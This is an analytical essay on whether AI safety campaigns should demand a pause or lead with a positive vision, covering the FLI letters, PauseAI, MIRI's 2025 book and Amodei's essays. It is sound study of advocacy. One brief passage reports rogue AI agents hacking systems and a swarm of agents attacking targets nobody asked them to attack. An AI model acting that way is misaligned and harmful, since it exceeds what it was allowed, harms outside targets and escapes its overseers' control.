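# Positive vision or pause: what each AI safety strategy can achieve in public opinion and policy

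## What is being argued about, and how to judge success

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. The worst such harms, human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, are called existential risks. People who work on AI safety mostly want advanced AI to go well, but they disagree about what to ask of the public, governments and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models). One camp asks those companies to stop, or asks governments to make them stop. Another thinks a campaign should lead with a good future that AI could bring, and ask people to support the rules needed to reach it.

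A campaigner has to choose between calling for a pause and offering a positive vision when writing a speech, proposing a law or building a coalition. The speech can begin with the dangers of AI or with the diseases it might cure. The law can forbid training runs above a certain size, or it can direct money and permission towards some kinds of AI and away from others. A trade union, a church and a software company might all support one of these laws but disagree about the other. A call to stop is easy to understand immediately. A call to build something different gives people something to support, but the campaigner has to explain what should be built, and coalition partners can object to each added detail.

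### What people ask for

It helps to distinguish the different demands called a "pause". In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing AI among people who all thought the technology was dangerous. According to *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, they could not agree on what a pause was, whether one was possible or whether it would help. Some meant a short halt just before AI becomes dangerous. Others wanted a halt until governments have a regulator in place, and a few wanted a total stop.

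A pause means halting the training of AI systems more capable than today's, either for a set time or until certain conditions are met. The best-known request for one is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

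A conditional pause begins only if tests show a stated dangerous ability or a missing safeguard. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised one in 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards needed at each level of AI capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

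A slowdown, or pacing, means deliberately developing AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), seven months after the pledge was dropped. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take the time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. A slowdown is harder to specify than a pause, because someone has to decide how fast is too fast and then measure the speed of development.

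A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, would not affect today's models or many better ones, but it would have no set end date. The Future of Life Institute launched the main call for such a ban on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories asked for a prohibition lasting until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports developing it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, lists among them the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The computer scientist Stuart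 Russell also signed, but he called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

A positive vision is a concrete account of a good future and how to reach it, offered as the reason to support a policy. A coalition of conservative, progressive and civil society groups issued the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which lists it among its open letters, presents it as a choice between replacing people in more and more roles and a better path where "trustworthy AI amplifies human potential" and strengthens communities.

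Many visions do not meet the part of that definition that reads "and of the way to it". *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers accounts of life after AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can match people at almost any task. Its main criticism is that these accounts tend to skip the dangerous period before that future, when AI is already powerful and nobody has settled who controls it. Another essay on the forum, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for*, goes further and argues that almost no one has set out a positive vision for what comes after superintelligence. By this definition, a promise that AI will cure cancer is not yet a full positive vision, because a legislator who believes it still does not know what to vote for.

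These demands are compatible, and most real campaigns mix them. The institute's 2023 letter ends by presenting the pause as a way to reach a "long AI summer", in which humanity would use the systems it already had for everyone's benefit while society adapted. Its 2025 press release pairs the ban with a "pro-human AI renaissance" based on controllable tools for health, energy and education. Amodei's essay opens with the diseases AI could cure before asking for slower development.

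A positive vision can also include delay. The survey *Mapping Positive Visions* describes a family of "waypoint futures", based on the premise that people do not yet know enough to make permanent choices about values and should therefore aim for a safe intermediate state from which later generations can choose better. Anyone who holds this view has to assume that humanity gains more from what it learns by waiting than it loses through the delay, which is close to what advocates of a pause believe.

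The disagreement is mostly about what comes first and what a campaign gives up when it has to choose. If it spends twenty minutes on miracle cures, listeners may want AI sooner. They may agree with all of a twenty-minute talk about extinction but see nothing they can usefully support.

### The letter of March 2023

The argument had gone on among specialists for years before *Pause Giant AI Experiments* brought it to the public. The letter is dated 22 March 2023 and came out on 28 March, two weeks after GPT-4. Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote it in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits.

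The letter asked for a six-month pause that was public and verifiable and included all the key companies. If they did not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check. The letter also asked governments to set up AI regulators, track large stocks of computing power, establish liability for harm and fund safety research. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published three days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute suggested defining "more powerful than GPT-4" by the amount of computation used in a training run. The institute conceded that the governance measures would take longer than six months, and hoped that the pause would "help channel the political will".

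The letter drew 31,810 signatures, including those of Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. That number is weaker evidence of support for a pause than it looks. The institute admitted that pranksters had added some false names before the official launch, and said it had corrected this for the prominent signatories. More importantly, *Pause For Thought* reports that the organisers of the later debate could find nobody to defend the six-month pause, although many of the participants had signed. They had signed a compromise to support some other position near it.

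Critics responded within days, with different objections. Several thought the request unworkable. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* quotes Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, who heard much talk of pulling the plug but was "not sure there is a single plug". The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that only governments could stop every team, and that halting a technology they did not understand would be terrible policy. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an industry-funded think tank, thought a pause would give China an advantage. The institute replied that six months is too short for anyone to catch up.

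The sharpest criticism came from researchers whose own work the letter cites. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with some of the recommendations, such as labelling synthetic media, but accused the institute of fearmongering and hype. They wrote that existing systems were already exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power, and called for regulation that forces companies to disclose how they build their models and to answer for the results. They dismissed both the letter's hopeful future and its warnings as a distraction, "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". A campaign built on a positive vision may therefore not win over everyone who dislikes talk of extinction.

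No pause followed. On the letter's first anniversary, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) that the companies had, if anything, sped up. He also pointed to a good deal of government activity in the same twelve months, including an executive order from President Biden on safety testing and a declaration by 28 countries at the first global AI Safety Summit, in Britain.

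After the superintelligence statement of October 2025, the next big step came from inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement did not yet call for a slowdown. Amodei's essay in September did call for one, and Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported that two of his chief rivals supported him. Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the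 dangers of stronger ones, so the labs would have had no good use for the extra months.

### Five outcomes

Campaigners tend to count whatever they can see, such as signatures, headlines and poll results. None of these is the thing they ultimately want. A fair test of a strategy looks at five outcomes separately:

- opinion, or which side people take when someone asks them;
- salience, or how much the issue weighs with people when they vote or act;
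- organised action, such as joining, donating, protesting, lobbying or signing a statement that one's employer may dislike;
- law or a binding commitment, which a company cannot simply drop when it becomes inconvenient;
- a real change in the pace or safety of development, compared with what the companies would have done anyway.

People's opinion on an issue is different from its salience, which is how much they care about it. A voter can sincerely tell a pollster that AI should slow down and then choose a candidate based on housing prices. A politician can ignore that voter's view of AI without losing the vote. A smaller group that cares intensely can matter more, because its members write letters and remember how their representatives voted.

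The Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can propose without being dismissed, also sits between opinion and law. A campaign can widen the window without winning its actual demand, and Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says that this was the plan in 2023. He told Semafor six months after the letter that he had never expected an immediate pause (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*). His main aim was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, because many who were anxious about AI had kept quiet for fear of looking like "Luddite scaremongers". He was delighted with the result: Senate hearings, politicians asking questions in public, and a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. The public conversation did widen, but Tegmark has an obvious interest in describing the letter as a success, and he was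 speaking after it was clear that no pause would come.

The same letter shows how success can stop partway. Tegmark reported that opinion was favourable and that the Overton window had moved. The letter's effect on law is less clear. Aguirre counts the European Union's AI Act among the developments of the following year, but the institute said in its March 2023 FAQ that it had already supported the Act, so the letter cannot have started it. The letter had no visible effect on the pace of development in its first year.

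The reason is that different people decide at each step, and they have different amounts to lose. A survey respondent gives up nothing by favouring a pause, and a senator gives up only an afternoon to hold a hearing. A company that stops training while its competitors continue may lose its customers and its best researchers, even if all its staff think that stopping would be wise. *Pacing the Frontier*, which comes from employees of AI companies, says that each company and each country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem. Industry leaders increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary, but none of them is in a position to go first. Persuading the public further does not remove that obstacle unless it leads to a rule that binds the competitors too.

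The pace of AI development can also change without a campaign. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused some of its AI training in September 2026 after hacks by rogue AI agents. That month, Amodei said he wanted a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Both reasons were events inside the industry. Years of public argument may have made it easier for him to say he wanted a slowdown, but that is much harder to show.

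## The case for demanding a pause

The six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter never happened, but campaigners still call for a halt, for two independent reasons. First, they argue that a pause is attainable because frontier AI depends on specialised chips that only a handful of companies can make. Second, they expect people who rally around the demand to also push for lesser safety measures, which may pass even if a pause never does.

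Whether a pause would be good policy is a separate question from whether campaigning for one would do good. *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, a 2023 conversation between Elmore, Miles and jacobjacob, includes two people who answered these questions differently. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, had become convinced that pausing was better than not pausing. He still did not know whether campaigning for a pause would leave the world better off, because politics seemed to him so chaotic that an action could easily have the opposite of its intended effect. Holly Elmore, who was organising protests for a pause, mentioned a fellow organiser who was unsure that a pause was good but more confident that advocating one was.

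### Who makes the demand

Many people in AI safety belong to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. *Pause For Thought* recounts that Elmore, who now directs PauseAI US, argued that they should be more willing to take their case to the public. Effective altruists had long worked with companies and regulators but were less confident with protests, advertisements and campaigns. Yet the public in most Western countries already disliked AI, so anyone who wanted to stop it had democracy on their side.

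PauseAI is a separate organisation, despite the name. Joep Meindertsma started it in 2023 on a chat server. By mid-2026 it had national groups in more than fifteen countries and had spent less than $600,000 in all, according to da Rui and Fournes's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Maxime Fournes, a former AI engineer, is PauseAI's chief executive.

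By its own account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked mainly on the technical problem of building smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe from 2000 to about 2022 (MIRI, 2025). The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* explains that the institute turned to campaigning in 2023 because policymakers had begun to discuss extinction and it saw "a glimmer of hope" that governments might act. It now wants an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It leaves protests to other groups and addresses policymakers, their advisers and the general public.

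### From a slogan to a treaty

All three campaigns begin with a demand short enough for a placard. Elmore told Miles that "Pause AI" makes good use of the few words a campaigner gets. Listeners seldom work out how a pause would operate, but they take away the idea that AI is dangerous, that there is a remedy that does not involve building more of it, and that they can support that remedy. She contrasted this with slogans about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. Someone who misunderstands an alignment slogan may end up supporting the opposite of what the campaigner meant, while someone who half understands "Pause AI" will still support roughly the right thing. The slogan also puts the burden on developers to show that AI is safe before they proceed.

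Miles thought people could also misunderstand this slogan by taking it to cover every kind of AI, including harmless specialised systems that save lives. Elmore replied that she did mean to pause both development and deployment, and that she was not very concerned if people came away with a picture of AI biased towards danger. The broad reading is a problem for anyone who wants to stop only the most capable models, and opponents can easily object that a pause would stop medical AI too.

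Da Rui and Fournes also argue for a single demand because no movement can rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". In replies to critics, Fournes adds that a movement built around a precise request is harder for outsiders to take over. This preference for precision is in tension with Elmore's view that the slogan works because it gives a direction and leaves out the details. PauseAI addresses this tension by keeping the slogan and putting the details in a proposal for a global moratorium on training the most capable systems, with verification and a standing body to enforce it.

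Next, the campaigner has to turn unease into concern that people will act on. PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* tells volunteers to cite leading AI scientists, because the danger sounds so extreme that people tend to dismiss it at first. It asks volunteers to use simple language and show that they are worried or angry. It also tells them not to say that AI will take over or name the year when it will match humans, since nobody can predict that, and a significant chance of disaster is enough to justify caution. Volunteers are also meant to give people hope, because people who think the outcome is inevitable do nothing. For this, the document points to broad public support for a pause and to past international bans, such as those on ozone-destroying chemicals and blinding laser weapons.

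MIRI is much less tentative. Its 2025 book predicts that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." MIRI (2024), which sets out the institute's communications strategy, explains why it is so blunt. Legislators work by compromise, and MIRI expects ordinary politics to weaken a safety law until it is useless. It thinks legislators will pass a strong enough law only if they understand that the alternative would kill everyone, including their own children. In *Book Review*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander reports that when he asked MIRI why he should fund it and not a more polished organisation, the answer was "moral clarity."

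A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at five percent can join PauseAI without changing their mind. They would have to raise that estimate a lot to accept MIRI's conclusion, but anyone who does accept it has a much stronger reason to refuse half measures.

Private concern does little for a campaign, so the third step is to make it safe to express. Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares politicians to fund managers. Fund managers lose clients if they lose money alone, but not if everyone else loses money too. A politician who voices an unusual fear runs the same risk, but once enough serious people have voiced it, speaking up becomes the cautious choice. That widens the Overton window, the range of positions a politician can safely take. MIRI wants to go further and "shatter" the window. It reports that many people in more diplomatic organisations agree with it in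 private but say something weaker in public, which gives MIRI an opening to state the view candidly.

The fourth step is pressure on politicians. At PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the organisation's position but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes think this support is what AI policy lacks. An expert can persuade a legislator in one meeting, but to act, the legislator would have to fight a growing industry when no voter has asked for it. In a comment on their essay, an Australian volunteer wrote that a politician's staff had claimed never to have heard from a constituent about AI, at a time when surveys found most Australians worried about it.

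PauseAI therefore wants many voters to write to their representatives, even if they write badly. It has built a tool that lets a supporter send a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. Da Rui and Fournes rely on the social movement researcher Charles Tilly, who held that politicians respond to a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. One-minute emails are good evidence of a movement's numbers but not of its commitment, since a politician's office can probably tell that they took little effort.

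The last step, from domestic pressure to a treaty, is the longest. Da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for an international pause:

- a public mandate visible enough to reward the leaders who sign;
- agreement among experts and other elites that pausing is the responsible course;
- enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive;
- a technical and legal framework that is ready to use;
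- the capacity to turn a sudden event into political action.

They think a movement can help with the mandate, the political will and the response to events, and leave the rest mostly to experts and policy organisations. When public interest surged later in 2026, Fournes and his colleagues tried to use such an opening by urging people in AI safety to drop everything for a few days and contact journalists and legislators. They wanted Donald Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, and Britain to convene a summit for one.

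PauseAI is weakest in the countries that matter most for this step. It has no organised presence in Asia and leaves the United States to its namesake. One critic, who otherwise liked the strategy, guessed that a treaty was three times more likely if American policymakers pushed for it than if Australian ones did, but admitted having no evidence for the figure. Volunteers replied that a country allied with neither superpower could propose terms that neither would see as surrender. That is possible, but the American and Chinese governments would still have to want an agreement.

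### The 2025 book as a campaign

The largest attempt to start this chain was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published on 16 September 2025. Soares described it in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* as a concise work of about 60,000 words for a broad audience. MIRI treated publication as the start of a campaign. Its post *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) offered discussion questions, help finding facilitators and possibly copies of the book to people who wanted to form reading groups. A website carried longer answers to objections and a draft treaty.

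The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* list for combined print and electronic nonfiction and number eight for hardcover nonfiction, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. A reader there wondered what the ranking meant, given how few Amazon reviews the book had. By December 2025, MIRI had counted endorsements from people as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and former US Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and millions of views of the authors' interviews. By June 2026 the book was available in seven other languages.

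These numbers measure exposure, and MIRI has less evidence that the book changed anyone's mind. Several members of Congress told the institute that the book had influenced their thinking, which is encouraging, but the account is second-hand and doesn't name them. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) mentions a survey taken before and after a talk by Soares at Harvard, and says that the talk "made waves". But people who choose to attend a talk on extinction are an unusual group, and a survey taken at the event doesn't show how long the effect lasts. MIRI wrote in December that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence, and it was still hoping to hire someone to measure which arguments worked.

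The book was also an expensive way to reach people, costing far more to produce and promote than it earned. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million on all its work in 2025, and the fundraiser that followed brought in just over $1.8 million against a target of $6 million. MIRI would say that sales are the wrong measure because the book was meant to raise an alarm. A better measure would be how many readers took action, but MIRI has not published that number.

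Reviewers disagreed about how persuasive it was. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but less coherent, with examples that did not quite make sense. She could not guess whether its intended general readers would find it convincing. Anton Leicht, a critic of AI safety campaigning, thought the title alone was a bad sign for a first big attempt at public engagement.

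There are some signs that the subject became easier to raise. At the end of a public debate that included Soares, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson declared support for a treaty banning superintelligence. In April 2026, seven months after the book came out, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted an online forum on the existential threat of AI, where he said that the Senate had held "no serious discussion about this existential threat." There was a great deal of other AI news in those months, so nobody can say how much the book contributed even to these events.

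### Asking for a pause and getting something less

Da Rui and Fournes call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal". Fournes says the movement's real product is a large group of people who understand catastrophic risk and will support a wide range of good policies. His examples are red lines that no developer may cross, an international AI agency, ways to verify what developers are doing, and the capacity to pause later. The demand for a pause recruits these people and keeps them united. He and da Rui say they would back a better means of preventing catastrophe if one appeared.

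Fournes's claim is stronger than Tegmark's account of the 2023 letter, in which asking for a pause made people feel free to discuss slowing down. The Overton window can narrow again when the news changes, but Fournes thinks the supporters will remain. They can write to a legislator about a bill next year, and punish one who gives in to lobbyists.

A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, pointed out that the US administration had banned Fable, a model made by Anthropic, although no visible public constituency had asked for the ban. Fournes conceded that politicians sometimes act without public pressure, but replied that "what one executive can do overnight without a constituency, another one can undo". His narrower argument is that a lasting, international pause needs public pressure as a counterweight, because it runs against both the industry's interests and the government's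 wish for supremacy.

PauseAI's activists already make both ambitious and modest demands. According to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, they used their 2026 conference to ask for a treaty between the United States and China to halt frontier development, and for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a much milder bill. A legislator who finds the treaty absurd can still support the bill.

By contrast, MIRI believes that nothing short of a worldwide shutdown will prevent catastrophe, so a law requiring companies to publish safety reports would not reassure it. MIRI also makes what it calls a less dramatic request for an "off-switch", meaning the controls and legal procedures governments would need to stop dangerous development if they later chose to. It values this because it keeps a shutdown possible. In June 2026 Anthropic came close to this smaller request when it supported being able to slow or temporarily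 halt frontier development if safety work falls behind. There is no evidence that MIRI's campaign was the reason. MIRI immediately urged its readers to ask politicians for an international halt.

So the argument that campaigners can win something by asking for more depends on what they win. Fournes counts almost any serious safety rule as a gain. MIRI counts a rule as a gain if it makes a halt easier, but thinks it may do harm if it persuades politicians that they have dealt with the problem.

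### Objections and replies

Opponents most often say that a pause would help a country's rivals. R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* argues that even a temporary limit would weaken democracies in competition with China, and notes that the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* makes the same point about nuclear weapons, which spread despite a nonproliferation treaty. But in the 2023 debate, pause advocate David Manheim argued that more countries would have nuclear weapons without international cooperation, so an imperfect treaty can still be worth signing.

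PauseAI's main reply is that it asks for a binding international treaty and never for a unilateral pause. It also points out that leading Chinese scientists have signed statements on catastrophic risk, and that China's AI safety framework has listed loss of control among its concerns since 2025. This answers the objection but makes the demand harder to campaign for. A voter can ask a senator to support a national law, but if that law would take effect only once China agreed, the senator could endorse it without taking any further action.

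A related worry is that the most careful companies would stop first. *Pause For Thought* argues that under a weakly enforced pause, firms that care about safety would obey and the others would catch up. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose expected the least cautious researchers to join labs in countries without a pause, often working remotely. She also thought that safety research could not flourish while research on capabilities was on hold, because the two were almost inseparable. Campaigners reply that uneven compliance is a reason for strict enforcement, and that export controls on chips could slow countries that refuse to join.

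Weak enforcement is a bigger problem for a pause than its supporters tend to admit. *We're Not Ready*, an essay sympathetic to slowing down, considers a pause ordered by one president, patchily enforced and likely to end with the next election. Hardware and training methods would keep improving in the meantime. When the pause ended, companies could use all that progress at once, and AI might advance in one jump instead of gradually. The essay tentatively considers such a pause a bad outcome, but a campaign for a pause might obtain just this sort of compromise. Campaigners who plan to settle for less need to decide beforehand which lesser measures they would oppose.

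Other critics ask when a pause would end. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, pointed to temporary moratoria that became permanent, including some on genetic engineering. Elmore and De Simone answer with conditions for even considering superintelligence. Institutions would need safeguards that people have strong reason to trust, and governments would need plans for mass job loss. No private company or single nation could control the technology. The world would have to give broad consent, perhaps in a global referendum, and people would have to think more deeply about future generations.

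The list shows that a pause could end in principle. A listener who hopes that AI will cure a disease in their lifetime may still conclude that it never would, because there has never been a global referendum and nobody knows how to certify a change in moral outlook. Elmore and De Simone try to persuade this listener by presenting the pause as progress. They use the Boeing 737 MAX that lost a door in midair to argue that people want aircraft to be safe before they want them to be new. The comparison explains why caution is sensible, but an aircraft maker gets a certificate by passing known tests, and their list has no such tests.

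Leicht makes the sharpest political objection, calling pausing "bad policy and worse politics" in *Press Play To Continue*. He was writing in spring 2026, just after Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to stop data centre construction, and he granted that the pause campaign had won a run of publicity successes. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that people propose a pause because they consider milder policies inadequate, so it is no use recommending milder policies to them. That is a fair defence of their sincerity, but it does not show that demanding a pause will win votes.

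Leicht also argues in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that people join a movement for vague ideas and specific requests, and judge its success by those requests. If leaders later change the request, he says, they look like traitors and the movement splits. If he is right, Fournes cannot recruit people with "pause" and then lead them to support a testing law. Fournes relies on organisation to prevent such a split. National groups sign a charter and use PauseAI's name under a licence that the centre can revoke. Disappointed volunteers can still leave, even if these rules keep their chapter on message.

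The CeSIA commenter also asked why few people attach themselves to PauseAI when surveys find that people want to slow down or pause, and why the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence drew far more support than PauseAI's similar one. Fournes credited the institute's reach, since it spent $17 million in 2024, and said that scientists such as Yoshua Bengio deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI to protect a middle position. Money may well explain the number of signatures, but Bengio's distance suggests that the demand itself also keeps some allies away from PauseAI. A commenter on *What happens after we stop AI* suspects that the message would limit support whatever the budget, because "Stop AI" offers only the prospect of things getting worse more slowly.

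The last objection concerns public criticism of people in the industry. If developing frontier AI is wrong, then so is working for a company that does it, and Elmore says so publicly, often naming individuals. In a comment on da Rui and Fournes's essay, an AI safety advocate complained that she had attacked him for attending a conference with Anthropic employees, as well as people who lobby Congress for AI safety. He said this made it hard to work with her organisation, and he was not satisfied when PauseAI replied that the quarrel was with another group. One of Elmore's staff responded that people who join AI companies otherwise hear only praise online and benefit from some scepticism. Another reader looked through Elmore's posts and found much in them persuasive.

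Stigma could deter some people from taking these jobs. But many employees of frontier developers signed the July 2026 statement on pacing, and a campaign that treats all of them as wrongdoers gives them little reason to sign the next one. A campaigner can demand a pause without accusing them. PauseAI's communication strategy, for example, describes a "global race to the bottom", which puts the blame on competition, so employees can still agree with it.

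### How to tell whether the demand works

Campaigners cite several results as evidence that demanding a pause is useful even if no pause follows. Da Rui and Fournes report that after the Brussels conference, Brando Benifei, one of the two lawmakers who led the European Parliament's work on the EU's AI Act, suggested extending the code of practice for general-purpose AI towards conditional limits on development. PauseAI's British chapter wrote an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which 60 policymakers signed. The resulting press coverage established that Google had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model.

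Benifei's suggestion fits the theory better, because a legislator heard the case for a pause and proposed something milder. It would count as a success only if he said that the campaign influenced him and the code then changed. The Google case shows what an organised group can do with a narrow complaint, but not that the demand for a pause helped, since a group with a different name might have obtained the same access with the same letter.

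Organisers' reports also need checking. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that people who came to a London march because of AI's present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord." An attendee disputed this, saying that the organising groups had agreed on the demand before the march and that the people who raised extinction at the tables afterwards already believed in the danger.

Better evidence would come from comparing places or people that differ mainly in their exposure to the campaign. PauseAI's national and local groups started at different times, so researchers could check whether legislators in areas with active groups became more likely than similar colleagues elsewhere to support testing or reporting laws. PauseAI now records how many supporters send emails, which it could not do before 2026. In a survey experiment, researchers could show half the participants a demand for a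 pause and then ask everyone about a modest safety law. Support for the law should be higher among those who saw the demand if it makes the law look reasonable, and lower if it makes all regulation look extreme.

PauseAI could easily test Leicht's prediction the next time a legislature debates a serious but limited bill, by asking its members to write in support and comparing the response with its campaigns for a pause. If they write in similar numbers and are still members a year later, Fournes has the constituency he describes. If most ignore the bill or denounce it as a sell-out, he has built a movement that can only ask for a pause.

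## The case for leading with a positive vision

A campaign that wins a pause has to say what comes next. A pause doesn't cure diseases or raise wages, and people who hoped AI would do so may feel that the campaign has taken those benefits away. Advocates of a positive vision want to describe the good future first and present any restriction as a step toward it. They disagree about what that future looks like, and above all about whether it includes superintelligence. Some expect safely built, very powerful AI to bring it about. Others describe a good life while superintelligence is delayed, and a few don't specify a future but describe how people should develop technology.

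### A future that powerful AI delivers

The best-known vision is *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in 2024 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote it partly because people took him for a pessimist. He says he focuses on the risks because they are all that stands between humanity and "a fundamentally positive future".

He first defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer, and able to work alone on a task for weeks. Millions of copies would run at once, at ten to a hundred times human speed. He then asks how much this intelligence would help, because other things also limit progress. Cells take time to grow, some data does not exist yet, and clinical trials need patients and permission.

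Amodei expects the largest gains in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers make many of these discoveries, often later than they could have. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR gene editing, but they took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that much more talent could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold and fit 50 to 100 years of medical progress into five to ten. He doubts a hundredfold gain because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. His forecast includes an end to nearly all natural infectious disease, perhaps 95 percent fewer cancer deaths, and lifespans of about 150 years.

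He is less confident about politics than about laboratory science. For poor countries he describes a "dream scenario" of 20 percent economic growth a year. He sees no reason to think that AI will promote peace or democracy by itself, so he proposes an "entente" of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, deny key equipment to rivals and share the benefits with countries that join. The essay is most detailed about medicine and least detailed about how people will earn a living once AI can do almost everything cheaply, which a worried office worker would ask about first. He offers a few guesses, such as a basic income, and says that nobody has a good answer.

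Amodei also explains why he planned to keep talking mainly about risks. He argues that market forces will bring most of the benefits whatever he says, but that the risks depend on what people do. This is a serious argument against leading with a vision, and Amodei wrote the most famous one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes his January 2026 sequel, which is about the dangers.

### A good future while superintelligence waits

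The future Amodei describes depends on someone building powerful AI safely and soon. People who doubt this can be done need a different positive vision. The usual one, in which today's world continues and AI kills nobody, will not excite people who are unhappy with today's world.

Keep The Future Human offers a modest alternative. The essay asks governments to close the "gates" to the most dangerous AI systems, meaning those that are strong in intelligence, generality and autonomy all at once. Systems that combine two of these properties need careful management, and those with only one, such as the Go player AlphaGo, are the least worrying. People could still use many kinds of AI, including clever systems that only answer questions, specialised scientific tools, and general systems no better than a human. This also addresses Rob Miles's worry that people would take "Pause AI" to mean stopping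 the harmless programs that save lives.

Some supporters of a pause are transhumanists, who hope to use technology to lengthen human life and extend human abilities. One route that appeals to them is to use drugs, genetic engineering and brain-computer interfaces to make people clever and wise enough to solve alignment, and to build superintelligence only afterwards. The other is to go without superintelligence for a long time and use weaker AI to help with ageing, disease and space travel.

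Even people who like these routes see problems with them. Nobody knows how much smarter humans would have to become, and altering a person's brain might also alter the values they use to judge the AI. The second route may not last, because chips and software would keep improving until somebody could build superintelligence almost by accident. Both routes are also much less detailed than Amodei's essay. A reader with a sick parent will notice that he gives a mechanism and a number of years for curing disease, while nobody has made a comparable estimate for what narrow AI could do during a pause.

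The AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, reported in Axios' *First look* (2026), is similar, though Rodriguez and Cox note that the project still expects very fast economic growth.

### Keeping development open and defensible

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, distrusts plans that aim for a fixed end state. *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (Toner, 2025) borrows a distinction from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies* between dynamism, a world of constant experiment, competition and adjustment, and stasis, a world that values stability and control. Toner thinks critics are wrong to call AI safety advocates anti-technology, since most of the advocates she knows love technology. She thinks the critics are bothered because some of the proposed remedies favour stasis. Her examples include licences for training frontier models,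 the hope that only one or two projects will lead the field, and a philosophical paper by Nick Bostrom that considers worldwide surveillance as protection against catastrophic inventions.

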